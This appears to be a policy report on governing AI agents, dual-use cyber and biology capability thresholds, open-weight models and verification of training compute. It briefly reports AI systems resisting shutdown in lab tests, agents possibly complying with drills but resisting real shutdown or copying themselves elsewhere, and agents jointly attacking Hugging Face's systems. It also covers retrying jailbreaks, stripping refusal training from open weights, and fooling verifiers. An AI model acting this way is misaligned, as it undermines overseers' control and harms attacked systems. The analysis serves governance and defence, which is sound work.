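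Shutting down an agent should not depend on its cooperation, since some AI systems have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. An agent that recognises a shutdown drill might also comply with it and then resist in a real emergency. Cutting off the agent's computing power and credentials from outside avoids much of this problem, because it works whether or not the agent recognises the drill. But it works only on machines the operator controls, so a successful drill could be misleading if the agent has enough access to copy itself elsewhere.

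### Groups of agents and agents from elsewhere

An agent that passes every test on its own may still be dangerous in a group. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an attack each time it runs. It would get through 300 trials without starting one about 97% of the time. If a company ran 20,000 such agents once each, independently, the chance that at least one would start an attack is about 86%. Agents may also influence one another. In July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it on the board, and hundreds of others joined the attack. To measure this risk, an assessor would have to test agents in large groups, which is expensive, and nobody has established how large the groups need to be.

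Traceable identity is the principle that most clearly needs cooperation between countries, because the people who have to identify an agent are often outside the company that runs it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If the attack had crossed a border between rival states, one government could have blamed another during those four days. Companies in different countries could agree on a common way to label their agents' traffic. The label would have to come from infrastructure that the agent cannot alter, and it would not help with agents whose operators choose to hide them.

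## Setting limits for dual-use capabilities

An agent that follows its instructions perfectly is still dangerous if the person giving them means harm. Limiting that danger means dealing with dual-use capabilities, which are abilities that can be used for good or harm. Governments worry most about agents' ability to break into computer systems and to make or alter dangerous pathogens.

### Why attackers and defenders want the same model

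The United Nations Panel uses the Firefox web browser to show how AI is changing computer security. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The flaws were already in the code, and AI made them much easier to find. The search is the same whether someone plans to report a flaw or use it to break in, so a model too weak to find flaws for an attacker would also have been too weak to help Firefox's developers.

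Even a security fix can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding more flaws therefore protects people only if the fixes reach them quickly.

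The work of attackers and defenders differs more once someone has found a flaw. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of building working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. A limit could focus on building attacks, but defenders also build them to prove that a flaw is real and that a fix works. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

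Biology has the same difficulty, since medical research routinely uses the techniques for growing cells and assembling viruses. Banning models from helping with these techniques at all would do a lot of damage, so most proposals try to set a capability level above which a developer must add protections.

### How to build a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which agreed safeguards or consultations are meant to begin. (Some rules use training compute, the amount of computation that went into a model, as a rough substitute.)

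The designer of a threshold has to name a harm, the people who might cause it, and the task that AI would make easier for them. "Cyberattacks" is too vague to test. A state intelligence service already employs expert hackers and gains little from a model with the skills of a junior professional, but an untrained criminal gains a great deal. A threshold designed only with beginners in mind may miss a model that mainly helps experts. Evaluators test models on a harmless substitute for the real task, and if the substitute is much easier or harder, the threshold will be in the wrong place.

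The wording of a threshold can also leave room for disagreement. A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Two competent evaluators could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how strong a target's defences must be for it to count as "hardened".

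The next choice is how to measure uplift, the advantage a model gives people over the other means available to them. Suppose one model raises beginners' chance of success at a task from 0.1% to 1%, and another raises their chance at a different task from 40% to 60%. The first increase is tenfold and the second only 1.5-fold, but if 1,000 people attempted each task, the first would produce 9 extra successes and the second 200. A threshold that uses only the ratio would ignore the number of people likely to try and the damage each could do.

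The comparison also goes wrong if "other means" includes the previous generation of AI. Suppose a rule applies when a model makes success 1.5 times as likely as existing tools do. Five successive models that each improve on the last by a factor of 1.3 would each fall below that threshold, although together they would make success 3.7 times as likely. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, avoids this problem, but it makes a new model look dangerous even when it adds nothing to what people can already download.

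The right limit depends on how much risk people will accept, so no experiment can determine it, but measurement can show how much margin to leave. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, they grow by about 44% between quarterly tests. An evaluator who wants a warning before models reach a dangerous level would have to set the warning threshold below 70% of that level.

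In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million. A rule that set the threshold at eight hours would have to specify the token budget, or the same model could fall on either side of the threshold.

Finally, crossing the threshold must have a consequence. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model after saying it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Acting despite this uncertainty makes sense when tests are noisy, because the developer then has to show that the model is below the threshold. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts to get prohibited cyber help in OpenAI's test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

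That is a big improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users across conversations and refuses more of their requests, which makes repeated attempts harder. But stricter refusals also turn away some defenders.

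### What a trial with 153 novices found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public study of uplift in a physical laboratory, conducted near Boston between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters.

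Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks, three of which stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three main tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with a larger share of participants completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

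These results are evidence against a very large effect from the models of the time, but they do not rule out a substantial one. For the main result, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval.

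The trial had little statistical power because few people in either group completed the main tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. An 80% chance would have required roughly 800 participants. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. If a government had set a threshold at twice the success rate, this trial could not have determined whether the models had crossed it.

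Hong and colleagues' result may not hold for later models, and they warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the study ended. Participants struggled when models gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors of this kind. Users may also get better at asking for help, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, the people who used AI most did no better than the rest.

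Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the steps into one project, so a real attacker would find the work harder. The result is best used as a baseline. A government that wants to know about today's models needs a new trial, and that takes time. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026.

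### What happened on a simulated company network

Tests of cyber capabilities are quicker, because a computer can host both the attacker and the target. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in a later round, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI noted at the time that such results did not show how models would perform against a defended company.

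AISI's next range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research and has strong security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row in about one series out of 20, so these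 results do not prove perfect reliability, but even a 78% success rate would be alarming at that price.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, and no person or AI system was watching the network and responding. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

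Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same model, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It is hard to tell whether this contradicts AISI's result, because the two evaluators built different targets and AISI's models started from a better position than planned. A developer disputing the meaning of "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold could cite either evaluation.

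AISI also did not measure uplift. Zero Energy shows what a model can do alone, while the biology trial measured what people could do with a model's help. This difference matters less when a model needs no skilled user, because anyone who can pay for the run and get past the safeguards can use the capability.

### Why open weights are a special case

Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Publishing the weights removes these safeguards, and the developer cannot restore them if it later discovers a dangerous ability. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people with the weights can often easily reverse that training.

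Some recent open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. Criminals and spies are also trying such tools. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

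A developer of open-weight models can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Users can't switch this safeguard off as they could a filter, but someone with the weights and suitable data could train some of the missing skill back in. Hacking skills are also hard to leave out because they rely heavily on general programming and reasoning, which make a model useful for other work.

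Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai initially gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Staged release gives defenders a head start and time to discover problems, but it does not limit what people can do with the weights once they are public.

### How much time a restriction buys

If a company restricts a powerful closed model, attackers have to wait until an open-weight model catches up. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this lag for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between the closed models GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some scores come from only a few tests, so the estimate of the lag is rough.

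Suppose a developer finishes a model and shares it only with selected defenders. If open-weight models lag by six and a half months, one will match it in about 200 days. If vetting the defenders takes 30 days, fixing and testing a typical flaw takes 60, and users need another 30 to install the update, then defenders have to find a flaw between day 30 and day 110 for the fix to be installed before the open-weight model catches up, which gives them about 80 days to search.

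The lag could also be shorter. AISI compared release dates and found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch counted up to October, although Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after the comparable closed models. If the lag were four months, the delays in this example would use up all 120 days. Faster updates would then help more than a tighter restriction. The NCSC advises organisations to install fixes within hours and expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

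In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept out of the wrong hands. He is probably right in the long run, but the restriction on Mythos delayed the spread of such abilities. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's index in April, and six months later no open-weight model had reached that score. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A restriction is useful if defenders use the delay, which can end before open-weight models catch up if a rival company releases a similar closed model with weaker safeguards.

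### What open weights are worth

Companies that restrict access to a model will tend to grant it to large organisations they already know. A hospital in a small country is unlikely to be among them, yet it may run the same vulnerable software. An open-weight model lets the hospital's staff, or a local security firm, search for flaws without anyone's permission. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights.

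Open-weight models are also often much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Low prices help both attackers and defenders, but defenders have far more systems to check.

The largest open-weight models are difficult for individuals to run. The files of the Chinese model Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended setup has 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. This difficulty reduces both the danger and the benefit of such models, but it may not last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

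The case for withholding a model's weights is stronger for a dangerous biological ability than for an equally advanced cyber one. Software can be repaired, so widespread access to a tool that finds flaws can eventually make everyone safer. Vaccines against a new pathogen take much longer to produce and distribute than software fixes. This distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may have both abilities.

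### Who sets the thresholds

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for AI help with chemical and biological weapons. They hoped to make progress by the Paris summit in February 2025, but that summit ended without progress on them.

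Companies have moved faster, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Developers know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks when a new ability appears. But each company sets its own thresholds, designs most of the tests and decides whether its model has passed, and it has a strong commercial interest in the model passing. The thresholds are also hard to compare, since one company's highest category may correspond to another's second highest.

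The Seoul promise let each signatory decide what counted as an intolerable risk, which weakens it. One of the 16 signatories, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), released GLM-5.2, the model that refused none of SaferAI's tasks. The release did not necessarily break the promise, because the company could set its own limit.

Governments have mostly formalized the thresholds that developers set themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the risks that companies must assess, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but requires each company to define its own risk levels. In the United States, officials held back GPT-5.6 without a defined standard for safety. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that officials were still debating how to release two restricted Anthropic models, and that there was confusion across the industry about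 how to measure AI risk.

A common threshold would let one country rely on another's judgement that a model had crossed it. The proposal to convene states when that happens depends on having such a threshold. It would also reduce the pressure on a careful company to match a careless rival. But governments would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, and some want dual-use capabilities for their own armed forces and intelligence services. They would also have to keep parts of the biological tests secret, because a detailed list of the steps novices find hardest would help an attacker.

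Zero Energy also suggests that a fixed limit can quickly become outdated. If governments had written that range into a treaty as a distant warning level, models would have passed it within the year. An agreement could instead specify the harm, the type of attacker, the comparison group and the test conditions, and let a technical body replace the tests as they become too easy. Governments could then compare results even if they still disagreed about the acceptable level. The agreement would need to include the countries whose companies release open-weight models, since a limit on closed models alone would delay attackers by only a few months.

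## Checking how much computing power is used

Governments that agreed on a capability threshold would want to know that no party was secretly training a model beyond it. They could not test a model they did not know existed, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips are harder to hide than software. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing power is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because it depends on physical equipment.

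Only a few companies can make AI chips, which are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), or the parts and machines needed to produce them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processor chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could monitor or even halt production at these points. Large clusters of chips are also easy to notice. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs industrial cooling.

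### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more per parameter. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so N counts only that part.

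A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.7 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. If each chip achieves 40% of its peak, the run would take about 100 days on 29,000 chips, or about eight years on 1,000. This gap makes verification practical, because an agreement could exempt universities and small companies and still cover every frontier run.

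If newer chips are three times as fast, about 10,000 of them could finish the run in 100 days, and 1,000 could finish it in less than three years. Speed also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip as 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. A limit on the number of chips would allow more computing with every generation, so a rule has to limit operations and specify how to count them.

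### What a verifier has to establish

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an influential early design. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, developers would keep records of how training had produced each snapshot, and governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

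*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. A verifier has to confirm that a developer did the computation it declared, that this computation followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. Anyone trying to cheat needs to defeat only one check, so the weakest one determines how reliable the whole system is.

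Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each, in principle, cover all four checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies). The last three need little new technology but may fail if only a few loyal staff know about a violation.

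Methods also differ in how much cooperation they need from the inspected country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates those that need little or no access from those that need the country's approval or special rules for hardware.

| Method | What it can reveal | Access needed | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | Ownership records, and sometimes the chips themselves | Partial export records exist |
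| Location check | Chips that have moved to another region | Software on the chip and a network connection | In use on a small share of chips |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | None | Usable now |
| Power records | Sites with a high, constant load | Help from the electricity supplier | Usable now, with many false leads |
| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or fake chips | Entry to the building | Established for exports |
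| Features on the chip | What the chip computed | Records from inside the chip | Available, but too easy for a state to defeat |
| Sensors and network taps | Undeclared work at a known site | Devices inside the data centre | Experimental |
| Re-running samples | False claims about training | Code, data and weights | Experimental |

### Finding the chips

A registry records the serial number, owner and location of every chip. It works best for new chips, which officials can follow from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace all but around a million of the rest. The 29,000 chips in the example above are less than 3% of that million.

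*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes testing a registry's accuracy by asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of an owner's chips had gone missing, a request for 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Staff would have to examine the chips that arrived, because the owner might send a replica or move a serial number to another chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using American embassies because their subject is US export controls, but rival powers would need a place they both trusted.

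Location checks require less handling. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can obscure the chip's location by delaying the reply. A dedicated fibre line can also make a distant chip seem close if the verifier assumes the slower speeds of ordinary internet routes. The check does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when smugglers may divert them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald as saying that some smuggled shipments contain 10,000 GPUs.

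The United States is beginning to use this method. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to install its tracking tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

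These measures help the US government check foreign buyers, but they don't let other governments check American companies, which a treaty between rivals would also require. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

Satellites can help find undeclared sites. They work well for sites above about 10 megawatts, because a modest-sized building with large cooling towers looks unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-analysis software found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A site with just under 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites can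 reliably detect, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate one by one, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw constant power, so they can be mistaken for data centres.

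Computing use is harder to check when sites are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Some researchers have suggested that states could put data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied how detectable these would be.

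Inspectors who visit a site can count the chips and check their serial numbers, but a determined operator can fool them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege the men shipped servers illegally to China and put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in their place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' credentials in advance, and that inspectors check these on arrival and make sure the equipment works.

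Video inspection costs less than inspection in person, but the operator might replace the camera feed with AI-generated footage. Inspectors can make this harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Both kinds of inspection mainly check what a country has declared. In the late 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

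### Checking what the chips compute

The most direct record of a computation would come from the chip itself. A feature called secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a record of each training run. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any. But the operator has physical possession of the chip and plenty of time to attack it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

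A stricter version would have chips stop working unless they regularly received a licence. This could make even an undiscovered cluster useless, but it would also give whoever issued the licences power over other countries' computers. Nvidia argued against kill switches in 2025, saying hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*. Baker and colleagues mention limiting the licence issuer's power by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or by letting the verifier see licence requests without being able to refuse them.

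Monitoring devices separate from the chip do not rely on the chip's own security, and engineers can add some of them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Taps on the connections between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware to allow them. Taps also need unencrypted traffic or a copy of the encryption key.

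#### How much work can a power meter miss?

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter limits how much computation an operator can hide. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Suppose the declared work uses a fraction h of a machine's capacity, and each operation could honestly cost anywhere from r_low to r_high units of energy. A cheat does the declared work at the low cost and spends the difference on hidden operations that cost r_hidden each. Ignoring cooling and other overheads, the hidden work can be as large as

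h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

measured as a fraction of the machine's capacity. If h is 0.5, honest costs range from 1.0 to 1.4, and a hidden operation costs 0.5, the cheat can hide work equal to 40% of capacity, provided the machine has enough spare time to do it.

Kimpson and colleagues measured how much hidden work could go undetected on A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. When the verifier could re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

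Even that is a lot for a large cluster. If it applied to the 29,000 chips in the example, it would leave room for about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations in 100 days. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

#### Can a sensor recognise training?

Sensors may be better at identifying the kind of work than the amount. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip. A detector trained only on permitted work, which was idling and running a model, flagged anything different.

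The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with permitted work. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitoring 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to use a more reliable detector or monitor only a small sample of the chips.

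The operator could also sabotage the recording from which the detector learns. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training (90 seconds' worth) to the 340 samples used to set the alarm level made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely. The detector raised no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. Testing it with an obvious example of training would not have exposed the problem, because it still detected obvious training.

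This is promising evidence, but from an easy case. The chip ran a model with 168 million parameters, several thousand times smaller than the one in the example, and no operator adjusted the disguises to beat the detector. A frontier run spreads one model across thousands of chips, and the current it draws may look different.

#### Re-running part of the work

To check that a developer trained a model as declared, a verifier can repeat parts of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the steps and compares the results. The developer must commit to its records before it learns which intervals the verifier has picked.

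Suppose a run has 100,000 intervals and the developer has faked 1% of them. Re-running 300 intervals would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time and take 0.3% of the original computation. For the run of 10^26 FLOP, about 87 chips could re-run those 300 intervals in 100 days.

Repeating an honest run may not give exactly the same results. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that chips round numbers and add them in different orders, which changes the results slightly. If a machine keeps four digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each addition rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding.

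The verifier therefore has to accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026) sets the tolerance from the variation that honest runs produce, but any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might also be able to fake records that pass, so verifiers would need further tests of the code and data. Cryptographic proofs could give stronger guarantees, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

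Re-running the declared work tests whether it happened, and sensors are used to look for undeclared work, so the two methods complement each other. Re-running is the most intrusive method because it uses the developer's code, data and weights. It is politically realistic only if the verifier can do it without learning the developer's secrets.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more optimistic about checking the amount and location of computing power. These judgements are compatible because methods for counting and locating chips are much further along than methods for establishing what the chips compute. Political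 support is a separate obstacle, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that leaders are committed to cooperation.

### When computing power is a poor guide

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that once took 29,000 chips for 100 days would, two years later, take about 3,200 chips for the same period, too few for satellites to find reliably. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a particular capability forever. They see its purpose as overseeing the newest models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

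Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating most of the computation behind it, so its own training compute understates what it can do. Checks on chips would miss this unless the rules also covered access to the stronger model or counted the computation used to produce the answers. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it is a bigger problem for controlling the spread of an ability than for detecting the first model to have it.

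Splitting training across several sites would make satellite images less useful and make it more important to track chips from the factory. Thirty sites with about 1,000 H100s each could together do the run in the example, and none would stand out in a satellite image. But the developer would still have to obtain about 30,000 chips, and the sites would have to exchange data throughout training. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training this way will work with little loss of efficiency, so their proposals have to cover small data centres too.

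Perhaps the hardest objection to limits on training compute is that much computation now goes to running models. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to produce a token, a third of what it uses to train on one. Once the model in the example has processed about 5 × 10^13 tokens for its users, running it has taken as much computation as training it. A limit on training compute does not restrict this use, even though extra computation can help a model solve harder problems and a large cluster can run many agents at once.

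Developers could also disguise training as running models. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of computation as answering users. Kimpson's detector was tested on more conventional training, with frequent updates to the weights, so it may not work as well on reinforcement learning. An agreement could limit a cluster's total computing power whatever its use, but that would restrict a lot of harmless work.

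### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities. In the United States, a 2023 executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

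With the chips in the example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days. Outsiders would struggle to spot a site of that size. In a 29,000-chip cluster, the 5.9% of capacity that the best-equipped verifier in Kimpson and colleagues' study could not account for would be enough for such a run. These gaps matter less for the EU than they would for a treaty. The Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission usually knows that a model exists and can ask how the company trained it. A treaty would also have to detect models that a state or company trained in secret and kept for itself.

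The EU threshold is still useful for deciding which models deserve attention, because developers can estimate training compute before training, when there is no model to test. It is a poor measure of danger, since a dangerous model can fall below it if it is efficient or distilled, and a harmless one can exceed it. The Commission's power to designate other models partly makes up for this, but it needs evaluations to use that power well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes a treaty with a compute threshold that would trigger audits of the model, its security and the developer's governance.

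Proposed treaties set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. About 290 H100s running for 100 days would reach the lowest limit, and a few shipping containers could house them. Governments could lower a limit to keep up with better algorithms, but each reduction would make hidden clusters harder to find. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a limit that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 in just over four years.

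## Checking a model without exposing its secrets

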